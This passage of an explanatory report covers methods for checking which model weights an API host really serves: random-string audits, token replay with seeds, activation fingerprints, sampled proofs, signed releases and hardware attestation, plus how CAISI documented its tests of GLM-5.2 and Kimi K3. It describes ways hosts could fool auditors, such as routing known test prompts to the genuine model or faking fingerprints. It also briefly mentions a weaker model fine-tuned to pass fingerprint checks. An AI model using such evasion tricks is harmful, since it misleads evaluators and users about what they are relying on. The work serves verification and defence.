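The result is 0 if the two models' answers have the same frequencies and 1 if the models have no answers in common. If one model always outputs 42 and the other outputs 42 and 53 equally often, the result is 0.31.

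With all 40 combinations of task and language, the method could be set so that it wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, both rates were 10.6%. The smaller test needs very little output, but the method is less accurate when the reference runs on a different host. The method also excludes models that must reason before answering, so it doesn't apply to R1 as DeepSeek released it.

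Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use random strings to study gateways that may send only some requests to a cheaper model. Their method, IRIS, trains a classifier on strings from the claimed model and from likely substitutes. Before the audit, the tester measures how often each model produces a "tell", a string that is unusual for the claimed model. If the claimed model produces tells at rate $\alpha$, the substitute at rate $q$ and the endpoint at rate $f$, the share of requests that go to the substitute is about

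$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{f - \alpha}{q - \alpha}$$

If the rates are 2% for the trusted copy, 62% for the substitute and 20% for the gateway, the gateway is sending about 30% of requests to the substitute. API-TAIL can only flag such a gateway, whereas IRIS can estimate the share and identify the substitute, provided the tester collected samples from that model beforehand.

The number of requests needed depends on how distinctive the substitute is. If the claimed model almost never produces a tell, a single one is enough, and the tester can limit the chance of missing the substitute to $\delta$ by sending

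$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

requests. A substitute that gives itself away half the time and answers 10% of requests would need 60 for a 5% chance of a miss. At a 5% share, it would need 120. For closely related models, which rarely produce a clear tell, halving the share makes the audit about four times as long.

In simulated gateways built from 17 commercial and open models, IRIS used 80 requests per test. It detected substitution 85% of the time when 30% of the traffic went to another model, and wrongly flagged streams with no substitution 1.7% of the time. This average covers only the 218 of the 272 model pairs that the team had found distinctive enough. The other 54 include close relatives, which a host might be most tempted to substitute.

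### Average faults and rare ones

If one of a host's many servers is badly configured, an average over all requests can hide it. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, therefore reports two measures. For average fidelity loss, the team sends the same narrow question many times, counts the answers and compares their frequencies with the trusted copy's probabilities. For extreme fidelity loss, the team collects separate long replies, averages the gap between actual and expected surprisal over each one, and looks at the worst replies instead of the mean across replies.

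They applied both measures to seven hosted routes to DeepSeek models. Neither measure had much connection with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. On Terminal-Bench, which tests long tasks on the command line, the routes with severe extreme losses did worse as the model had to do more. This makes sense, since a single bad reply can ruin a long task but lowers a quiz score by only one point. However, seven routes are too few to establish the pattern.

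*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) gives each endpoint a fidelity score out of 100, based on how closely its token probabilities match a reference on 1,024 prompts. It classes endpoints that score at least 99.5 as faithful and those that score below 95 as quantised or modified. Among 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b, the 13 it classed as 16-bit averaged 99.7, and the six sold as "FP8", "Turbo" or "Fast" averaged 92.1.

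Because the labels came from the hosts, this result shows only that the score separates endpoints already sold under different names, although the paper presents it as detecting undisclosed quantisation. The reference was also another host's endpoint, Cerebras's, rather than a private copy. On its accuracy index, Artificial Analysis scored Cerebras at only 92% of its own reference deployment. A high fidelity score for gpt-oss-120b therefore means that an endpoint behaves like Cerebras's, which may not behave like OpenAI's weights.

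### What newer audits have found

The 2024 audit has had several successors, although none has repeated it on the same scale with a private copy of each model.

| Audit | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 31 endpoints for four Llama models | 11 differed from Meta's weights |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | 4 endpoints for three small models | 2 differed from the local copy |
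| Bruckner, 2026 | 34 pairs of hosts, each pair serving the same model | 10 pairs were far apart |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026 | 15 pairs of hosts serving one open-weight model | 14 pairs were distinguishable |
| Mei and colleagues, 2026 | 26 endpoints believed to be honest | None failed more than 6.9% of the time |

The results range from almost every pair being flagged to no endpoints being flagged, mainly because the auditors were looking for different things. Zhang, Zhang and Qin looked for any difference between two hosts, and attribute the differences they found to quantisation and low-level software. Mei and colleagues looked for replies that no reasonable configuration would produce, so the two audits could reach different results about the same host and both be right.

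The cut-off for the ten pairs was the distance that separates the closest 5% of pairs of different models, so Bruckner overstates the result by writing that the ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. The most extreme pair, Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama-3.2-3B, did differ by much more than the typical distance. But even Azure's and OpenAI's versions of GPT-4 differed by more than the cut-off, which an updated version or an added system layer could explain.

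Outright fraud seems more common among unofficial resellers, known as shadow APIs. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite another team's finding that about 45.8% of such endpoints failed a fingerprint check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. A tester who bought cheap access from a reseller therefore has more reason to check the endpoint than a tester who used an established host.

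### Which objections still stand

Cai and colleagues argued in 2025 that no test based on outputs was reliable against a determined host. When 20% of the replies attributed to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model came from an 8-bit copy, the MMD test did no better than chance. On smaller models, the test's power was below 0.2 even when every reply came from the 8-bit copy. Comparing replies at temperature zero also failed. On 100 prompts, no host's replies exactly matched those of the team's own copy, because of numerical differences between servers.

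API-TAIL and IRIS largely answer the objection about partial substitution when the substitute is a clearly different model, but not when it is a quantised copy. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell 8-bit copies from originals, and after 10,000 examples of each, the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Token probabilities give a much stronger signal than text, but many hosts don't return them, and they also vary with the software and the accelerator.

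Testing still requires a trusted copy. Running one of a flagship model takes expensive hardware, and anyone who can afford it might as well run the whole evaluation on it. The developer's API is a cheaper reference, but it may apply filters or serve a newer checkpoint. A mistake in the reference, such as the wrong chat template, would make every host serving the correct model appear to be serving a different one.

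A host can also treat auditors differently from other users by keeping a list of published test prompts and sending those to the genuine model. Wu and colleagues note that secret prompts only delay this, since the host sees them as soon as the audit begins. Requests for hundreds of random numbers are easy to spot. Bruckner suggests varying the wording, but this has not been tested. Researchers have also fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprint checks.

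The tester can partly avoid this problem by auditing the evaluation's own replies. The rank test and API-TAIL need only one reply to each prompt, so in principle a tester could score the same 500 replies that produced the published refusal rate. The host then couldn't serve one model to the auditor and another to the evaluator. Nobody has tried this on harmful prompts, and the tester would have to set the thresholds using similar prompts. With a reasoning model, the host would also have to return the chain of thought, because an answer can look surprising without the reasoning that led to it.

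If an endpoint's outputs clearly differ from the trusted copy's, a tester can narrow down the cause by making one change at a time to the copy and checking which one makes the difference disappear. The tester might lower the temperature, add a system prompt or load a 4-bit version. A change that removes the difference suggests the cause but doesn't prove it, because several changes can have similar effects.

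### Choosing a test

An 8B model sold as the 671B R1 is the easiest substitution to detect. Zhang, Zhang and Qin identified the right model among six Qwen3 models of different sizes 93% of the time from one string of random bits, and 99.8% of the time from eight. None of these studies compares R1 with the smaller models trained to imitate it, so the tester should also run GPQA-Diamond, on which R1 scores more than 20 points higher than the distilled 8B models.

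Telling an 8-bit copy from a 16-bit one is much harder. Gao and colleagues had good results, but Zhu and colleagues and Cai and colleagues mostly didn't, so passing a text-only test is weak evidence that the host serves 16-bit weights. If the host returns token probabilities, the tester should compare them with the trusted copy's, over many prompts and on more than one type of accelerator. If it doesn't, measuring the behaviour under study on both the endpoint and the trusted copy is more useful than trying to identify the precision.

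For a 10% mixture, the best choice at present is API-TAIL with 200 to 400 ordinary prompts, or IRIS if the tester has a good idea of the likely substitute. Whether the mixture matters depends on the report's claim. If the flagship refuses 50% of harmful prompts and the substitute refuses 20%, a 10% mixture refuses 47%. That three-point error won't change most conclusions about how often a model refuses. But if a report relies on a handful of alarming replies, all of them could have come from the substitute.

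## Tying a result to particular weights with hashes, signatures and attestation

Tests on an endpoint's replies can show that it behaves differently from the advertised model, but they can't identify which model files it uses. A tester who downloads a model can identify its files exactly, usually in minutes. Showing which files a remote host loaded is much harder, and most methods need the host's help.

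### What a name, a commit and a hash each fix

Most developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, where each model has a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. The repository's name, such as `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1`, gives the owner and the model, but the owner can replace the files without changing the name. The name is almost useless without the owner. _DeepSh*t_ (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025) reported ten days after R1's release that a search for "deepseek-r1" already returned more than a thousand models.

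A commit identifier, a 40-character string, specifies the state of the whole repository at one moment, so anyone who downloads that commit gets the same files. But a new commit doesn't always change the weights. When Moonshot fixed Kimi K2's chat template, the repository got a new commit but the weights stayed the same. A tester who recorded only the weights would have missed the fix.

A SHA-256 hash identifies the exact contents of a single file. It is a 256-bit number computed from the file's bytes, and changing one bit of the file gives a very different number. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. R1's weights fill 163 files, so a full record needs either 163 hashes or one hash of a list of those hashes.

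Two files can contain the same weights but have different hashes. Patodiya rebuilt faulty files from Ollama's library and at first compared hashes of the weights in the order they appeared in each file. This check wrongly reported every rebuilt file as different. The mismatch disappeared once Patodiya compared each block of weights with its counterpart, regardless of order. A tester whose hashes don't match should compare the weights themselves before concluding that someone has changed the model.

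### Telling a distilled model from R1 by its configuration

Each repository also contains a short text file, `config.json`, which the inference engine reads to assemble the model. It lists the number of layers (the successive stages of the calculation), the width (how many numbers represent each token between layers) and the size of the vocabulary. The table gives the values in DeepSeek's published files.

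| Model | Architecture | Layers | Width | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 7,168 | 129,280 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama | 80 | 8,192 | 128,256 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 | 36 | 4,096 | 151,936 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama | 32 | 4,096 | 128,256 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2 | 28 | 3,584 | 152,064 |

A tester who finds "Qwen2", 28 layers and a width of 3,584 has the 7B distilled model, whatever the folder is called. The 70B distilled model has more layers than R1 and is wider, so a higher layer count or width doesn't identify R1. R1 has more parameters because most of its layers contain 256 experts.

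The file is a good safeguard against honest mistakes. Someone could edit it, but the engine will normally fail to load the weights if the listed layers or width no longer fit them. The tokenizer is a useful second check, because the students keep the vocabularies of Qwen and Llama. However, DeepSeek gave the students its own markers for the user's and assistant's turns, so those markers alone don't identify R1.

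The vocabulary can even help identify a hosted model. Many APIs report how many tokens a prompt used, and that number depends on the tokenizer. If a tester adds a long paragraph to a prompt and the count rises by the number of tokens Qwen's tokenizer gives for it, rather than the number DeepSeek's gives, the endpoint probably isn't running R1. However, the host supplies the count and could falsify it.

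None of these checks separates R1 from R1-Zero, R1-0528 or V3, which all have the same architecture and dimensions.

### What matching hashes show about R1 and V3

Martin and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer found that three files in R1's repository had the same SHA-256 hashes as their counterparts in V3's. Two contain the code that defines the architecture. The third, `model.safetensors.index.json`, lists the name of each block of weights and the file that contains it.

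Martin and colleagues correctly treat this as strong evidence that R1 uses V3's architecture. It doesn't show that the models have the same weights, because none of the three files contains any. The index only lists what is in the weight files, so two models with different weights can have the same index. A tester who published only these three hashes would not have shown whether the model was R1 or V3, but hashes of the weight files would show which it was.

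The code files still belong in the record. R1's original setup required users to let code from the repository run on their machines. HiddenLayer found nothing malicious in that code but warned that it could change at any time. Pinning the commit prevents later changes from affecting a repeat of the test.

### Signed releases

A hash can show that two files match, but not that either came from the developer. A digital signature can link the files to the developer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a process in which a program hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, hash the files again and compare the results with the manifest.

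Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets publishers sign models without managing a key of their own. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore ties the signature to that identity and records it in a public log. The person checking the signature has to state which identity they expect, since a valid signature from a stranger proves little. Version 1.0 of a tool for signing models came out in April 2025. It works with Sigstore or ordinary keys and with models of any format or size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025).

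Few publishers and hosts seem to use signatures consistently. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the signing standard, worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models during upload. But few servers check the signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing signature checks when a server downloads a model "remains manual", although one tool can check signatures before a model starts.

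*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) finds that publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files, which people then edit. Such a signature would still be valid after someone broke the chat template.

A quantised copy has different bytes from the original, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that shows only who made it, not how faithfully they converted the weights. To check that, someone has to repeat the conversion from the original files and compare the results, as Patodiya did. Even a match doesn't show that the copy works, since Patodiya's faulty files matched too.

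### From the file to the model that answered

A tester can hash R1's files correctly and still send the test prompts to a host that runs different weights. Asking the host for a hash doesn't help, because the host can copy the right one from Hugging Face. The tester needs evidence that those weights produced the replies. Four methods provide it.

| Method | What the host provides | What the verifier does |
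|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The random seed for each reply | Runs the reply through a trusted copy |
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens | Runs the reply through a trusted copy |
| IMMACULATE | A commitment with each reply, and a proof on request | Checks the proof |
| Attestation | A statement signed by the hardware | Checks the signature and compares hashes |

### Replaying a reply with the same random numbers

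The engine samples tokens using a stream of random numbers, and a starting number, the seed, determines the whole stream. A verifier who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the claimed model should have chosen at each position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test called Token-DiFR.

Many engines, including vLLM, choose a token by adding a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, to the model's raw score $\ell_i$ for each possible token. They then pick the token with the highest total:

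$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

The verifier feeds the prompt and the host's reply into a trusted copy, regenerates the random numbers and calculates the same totals. If the host returned token $t^*$, its divergence at that position is

$$\delta = \max_i z_i - z_{t^*}$$

Suppose the raw scores are 2.0 for "Sure" and 1.6 for "Sorry", the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.8, and the temperature is 1. Adding them gives totals of 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest host should return "Sorry", for a divergence of zero. Returning "Sure" would give a divergence of 0.3. Rounding differences between servers occasionally change the choice, but in the team's tests over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages the divergence over many tokens and compares it with the range for honest servers.

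The verifier can run all the reply's tokens through the trusted copy in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them one at a time.

Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, a score on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of honest and faulty batches. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, with false alarms held below 1%.

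| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The abstract gives an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens, but AUC is not measured at a fixed false-alarm rate. Even so, 1,000 tokens is less than many single replies from a reasoning model. Tests that use only returned text need far more data and often miss 8-bit copies. The small temperature change went undetected because the honest servers used several types of hardware and differed from one another. When the verifier's hardware and software matched the host's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

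The verifier has to know exactly how the host turns random numbers into tokens, and the host has to accept a seed. The team hasn't tested the method with speculative decoding, which many hosts use.

At temperature zero, the output doesn't depend on random numbers, so a tester can apply the method to any host that serves an open-weight model. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's replies were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. At least two of these, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older Llama chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference, so the result doesn't show that they had quantised the weights more heavily. A dishonest host could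 also evade the test by serving the right model only when a customer asks for temperature zero.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which reveal much more about the weights than the chosen token does. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the host save the 128 largest activations in the final layer for every 32 tokens.

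To save space, the host sends a formula that passes through the largest activations instead of listing them with their positions. Suppose there were only two, a 3 at position 5 and a 7 at position 9. The line $y = x - 2$ passes through both, so the host can send its two coefficients instead of four numbers. The verifier runs the reply through a trusted copy of the model, finds the largest activations and puts their positions into the formula. If they are also at positions 5 and 9, the formula gives 3 and 7, which the verifier compares with the copy's values. A different model would have its largest activations elsewhere, and the results wouldn't match. The real formula is a polynomial with 128 coefficients and uses whole-number arithmetic. A 10,000-token reply needs about 81 KB of these fingerprints.

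Rounding makes some values differ even on honest servers, so the verifier rejects a reply only if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in size by roughly a factor of two or more, or if the rest differ too much in their finer digits. Honest runs across several types of hardware and software had at most 28 size mismatches. Secretly adding a system prompt, even a short instruction to praise tacos, caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. The team chose the limit of 38 after seeing the honest results, so its report of no false alarms isn't an independent test and is less convincing than the wide gap between 28 and 67.

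The gap is much narrower for 8-bit weights. Ong and colleagues say their method may reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit weights only if the host and the verifier use the same hardware and software. Activation-DiFR, a version by Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations differently. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly after four tokens.

Both methods show that the claimed model has processed a reply, but not that the model wrote it, which matters for safety tests. A host could have R1's 70B student write the reply, then run the text once through R1 to produce valid fingerprints. The tester would then be measuring the student's refusals instead of R1's. The host would still need the hardware for R1, so it would save less money. Token-DiFR catches this because R1 would have chosen different tokens with the same seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test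 where confidence matters most.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a check meant to spare the verifier from running the model. It reports that the check needs no graphics processor and adds about 1% to the host's time on a 13-billion-parameter model. The check doesn't prove that the whole calculation was correct.

### Proofs for a random sample of requests

A cryptographic proof can show that a host did a calculation correctly without anyone repeating it, but this is still far too slow for language models. Ong and colleagues estimate that creating and checking a proof for one 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 41 days.

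*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by having the host prove only a few replies. The host first publishes a hash that commits it to a full-precision version of the model. With each reply, it returns a hash of the token scores it calculated, which prevents it from changing them later. The auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and reveals itself only after receiving the replies. The host must then prove how far its scores were from those of the full-precision model.

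The proof compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. If one model gives two tokens 70% and 30% and the other gives them 55% and 45%, the distance is 0.15. With honest 16-bit servers running Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 on 0.017% of tokens. The share rose to 1.7% with 8-bit weights and 11% when the 8B model replaced the 70B model.

The auditor flags a reply if too many of its tokens exceed the limit. This caught 42% to 99% of replies from a smaller model, depending on the model and the type of question, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from 8-bit copies. Even a low rate is useful over many requests. If the host cheats on a share $\alpha$ of requests and the test catches a share $d$ of the bad replies, the number of requests needed to keep the chance of missing the cheating down to $\eta$ is

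$$N = \frac{\ln \eta}{\ln(1 - \alpha d)}$$

If a host cheats on 10% of requests and each cheated request has a 1% chance of being detected, the auditor needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of catching it. If the host serves 8-bit weights to everyone, about 230 requests are enough, even at the lowest measured detection rate of 1.3%.

These figures assume a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000 requests, which the team extrapolated from tests of only a few thousand. The limits would also need adjusting for R1, because the study treats 8-bit weights as cheating and R1's weights are natively 8-bit.

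Recording the scores slowed the host by 1% or less. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request, which is practical only because audits are rare. The prototype produced its proofs inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so the auditor still had to trust Intel, even though the abstract describes the method as working without trusted hardware. The host could use any accelerators for its normal service.

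### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators, such as the H100 and B200, extend this protection to language models. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key from the manufacturer. If that software hashes the weight files before loading them, the signed result can cover the weights too.

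The tester checks the manufacturer's signature on the attestation statement and compares the hashes in it with those of the published software and weights. Unlike the other methods, this doesn't require statistics, a trusted copy or many replies. However, the encrypted connection has to end inside the protected area. Otherwise, the host could show a valid statement from one server and answer from another. An aggregator that forwards the requests can break this link between the statement and the server that answers.

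Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slows Llama 3 8B on one H100. With a single request at a time, speed fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or about 15%. With 64 requests at once, it fell by only 3%. The test doesn't show how much protection would slow R1, which needs several accelerators that constantly exchange data.

Attestation requires the tester to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the host. Because the host has physical access to the machine, the guarantee depends on hardware that resists tampering by its owner. Someone outside the company also has to be able to inspect the software, since the tester learns nothing from the hash of a secret program. Attestation can also certify a faulty setup. If a server loads R1's exact weights with the wrong chat template, the attestation will be accurate even though the replies are poor.

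### What hosts offer

These methods have had little use outside research. The temperature-zero version of Token-DiFR works on existing services without special arrangements. For ordinary settings, vLLM already accepts seeds, but hosts that use it would have to let customers set them and disclose how they sample. TOPLOC had practical use in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a reasoning model with the help of computers whose owners didn't need to be trusted, but this was a training run rather than a public hosting service. IMMACULATE is a prototype.

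Attestation needs suitable accelerators and a host willing to publish the statements, which Cai and colleagues called the main barrier in 2025. Before starting, a tester should therefore ask the host whether it can attest the endpoint being tested and whether the statement covers the weights as well as the software.

### Running the weights oneself

A tester who runs the model themselves doesn't need to verify a host. They download a fixed commit, hash the files, check the configuration and keep a copy, and nobody else can change the model during the test. Token-DiFR and TOPLOC require a trusted copy of the model anyway, so verifying a host saves money mainly when the evaluation is large. If 500 replies average 4,000 tokens each, the host has to generate two million tokens, while the verifier might need to check only 10,000 of them.

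Testers who don't own the hardware can rent a server with eight H200s and load R1 themselves, which gives them control of the files, template and settings. The cloud company could in theory interfere, but it isn't selling access to a particular model and has little to gain by swapping the model.

Even renting a server may be impractical for the largest models. Kimi K3, for example, doesn't fit on one server with eight H200s. Testers also can't run weights that the developer hasn't released, and they can't learn about the developer's own service by running the weights themselves. In these cases they have to use somebody else's endpoint and rely on whatever evidence the host will provide.

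Self-hosting also requires readers to trust the tester, who could publish R1's hashes but mistakenly report results from a distilled 8B model in another folder. If the tester also published the replies, seeds, settings and exact prompts, anyone with R1's weights could replay a sample using Token-DiFR. If the replies came from the distilled model, R1's tokens would repeatedly differ from the published ones.

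## How evaluators document the model they tested

A tester who runs the weights on their own machines can know exactly what they tested, but readers must rely on the tester's account. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates Chinese open-weight models. It describes its setup in more detail than most testers do, but not enough for someone else to reproduce it.

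### How CAISI ran GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

CAISI downloaded the GLM-5.2 weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, which had H200, B200 and B300 accelerators. It didn't use Z.ai's API or any third-party host, and it warns that tests through those services may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A filter on Z.ai's service or a fault at a third-party host therefore can't explain any of CAISI's scores for the model.

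CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings for temperature, top-p, context length, reply length, system prompt and reasoning effort. It also kept the model's earlier reasoning as recommended, which matters because MiniMax's M2 lost 23 points on one agent test without it. For the mathematics tests, CAISI added a prompt from Z.ai's Hugging Face page that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt, a bigger loss than a well-made 4-bit copy usually causes. CAISI prints the prompt in full but not the values of the other settings, so a reader has to find out what Z.ai recommended in the summer of 2026.

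Z.ai's model comes in an unquantised 16-bit version and an FP8 version. CAISI served the FP8 version because it "seems to be the version" that Z.ai serves to its own users. The evidence is a listing on the aggregator OpenRouter. CAISI was right to hedge, since a listing doesn't prove what a company runs, and Z.ai could have changed its service at any time.

### What reproducing a developer's score can show

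CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's own tests, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, to rule out configuration errors and check that FP8 hadn't seriously reduced performance. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI (2026) repeated only GPQA-Diamond.

The value of a match depends partly on the number of questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of one run is

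$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

DeepSeek reports 71.5% for R1 on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, so the standard error is 3.2 points. About 95% of single runs with the real R1 should score between 65.2% and 77.8%. The table shows how far some other models' scores are from 71.5%, in standard errors. The R1-0528 score comes from a table CAISI published in December 2025, and the last row is for a hypothetical quantised copy that scores half a point lower than R1.

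| Model actually run | GPQA-Diamond (%) | Distance, 1 run | Distance, 4 runs | Distance, 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 28.1 |
| R1-0528 | 81.3 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 65.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Good quantised copy | 71.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

One run is enough to detect the 8B model. It will also usually distinguish the January flagship from the May one, which checking memory, speed or configuration can't do. But the 70B model's average is at the edge of R1's range, so a tester who had loaded it by mistake would get a score consistent with R1 about half the time. Averaging four runs narrows the range and reduces that chance to about 3%.

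Repeated runs are much less practical for checking precision. To have an 80% chance of noticing a one-point loss, a tester would need about 80 runs, or nearly 16,000 answers. Even that assumes that the developer's score is exact. If the tester averages $k$ runs and the developer averaged $m$, the standard error of the difference is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{m}}$$

If the developer ran the test four times, this can't fall below 1.6 points, however many runs the tester adds. A paired test is better.

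These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the formula treats every question as equally hard. If R1 always gets 110 of the questions right, always gets 25 wrong and has an even chance on the other 63, its average is still 71.5%, but its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 2.0 points. Prompts and scoring rules also differ between testers, and extra runs don't remove that difference. CAISI measured 72.6% for R1, and the 1.1-point gap from DeepSeek's figure could come from variation between runs or from different prompts and scoring rules.

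The same check is weaker for 2026 models, because many of them have similar scores. In CAISI's tests on GPQA-Diamond, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% (181 correct answers), Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% (180) and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.4% (179). If CAISI had loaded DeepSeek's model instead of Z.ai's, it could not have detected the mistake from the GPQA score. CAISI doesn't claim that the check identifies the model. It relies instead on having downloaded the files itself.

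Each of the five models' GPQA scores in CAISI's results table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198, so CAISI probably ran the test once per model. With a standard error of 2.0 points, a single run would fail to detect a three-point loss from quantisation about two-thirds of the time. CAISI doesn't print Z.ai's scores beside its own or give its AIME 2026 result, so readers can't see how closely the two sets of scores matched.

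Neither test involves tools, but many of CAISI's conclusions are based on agent tests, and Kimi K2 on vLLM showed that a model can write normal text while most of its tool calls fail. SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, would be better to reproduce. CAISI says its scores on that test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompts, agent programs and token budgets, so a mismatch would be hard to interpret. However, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on it, which it could hardly have done if most of its tool calls had failed.

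The reproduction check is most useful when the developer disputes the result. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek could have objected that CAISI had served the model incorrectly, but the GPQA match makes a serious fault in the weights or template unlikely. V4 Pro scored 46% on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, against 63% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and this gap probably reflects a real weakness. The match is weaker evidence that CAISI ran the model properly on PortBench, in which an agent rewrites programs in other languages, although V4 Pro's 74% on SWE-bench Verified suggests that its tool calls mostly worked.

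### The test of Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the model's hacking ability between those dates. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They don't explain those specifics or say who hosted the model, at what precision, or with what settings. They also don't mention reproducing any of Moonshot's scores. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability is based on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to exploit 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

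K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also report that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot has since released the weights. It also mentions the cyber result, so readers could easily assume the test used the released files. CAISI doesn't appear to have published a repeat of the test on those files. UK AISI and CAISI updated their page on 12 August but still describe the results as preliminary.

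UK AISI had planned to run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were public. CAISI may be less likely to publish a follow-up. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Associated Press doesn't connect this with Kimi K3. The centre has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Some of its joint work still comes out through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, for example, describes a set of chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre.

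The main K3 findings probably hold for the released weights anyway. A serving fault could have lowered the scores, but only a severe one would explain the distance from the American models. The safeguards finding is even more secure, because a hosted service can add filters to a model. If K3 didn't refuse when hosted, the bare weights are unlikely to refuse more, provided that Moonshot released the same checkpoint. K3 also leads GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but the size of the lead is less certain. CAISI's own report gives GLM-5.2 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, while the K3 page lists 24% without explanation.

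Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot launched K3's successor in October through its apps and API, with the weights to follow by 4 November. Moonshot also described deliberately reducing the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. A tester who measured that ability through the API in October would need to repeat the test on the downloaded weights to learn whether both versions had the same limits.

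### What CAISI's setup can and can't answer

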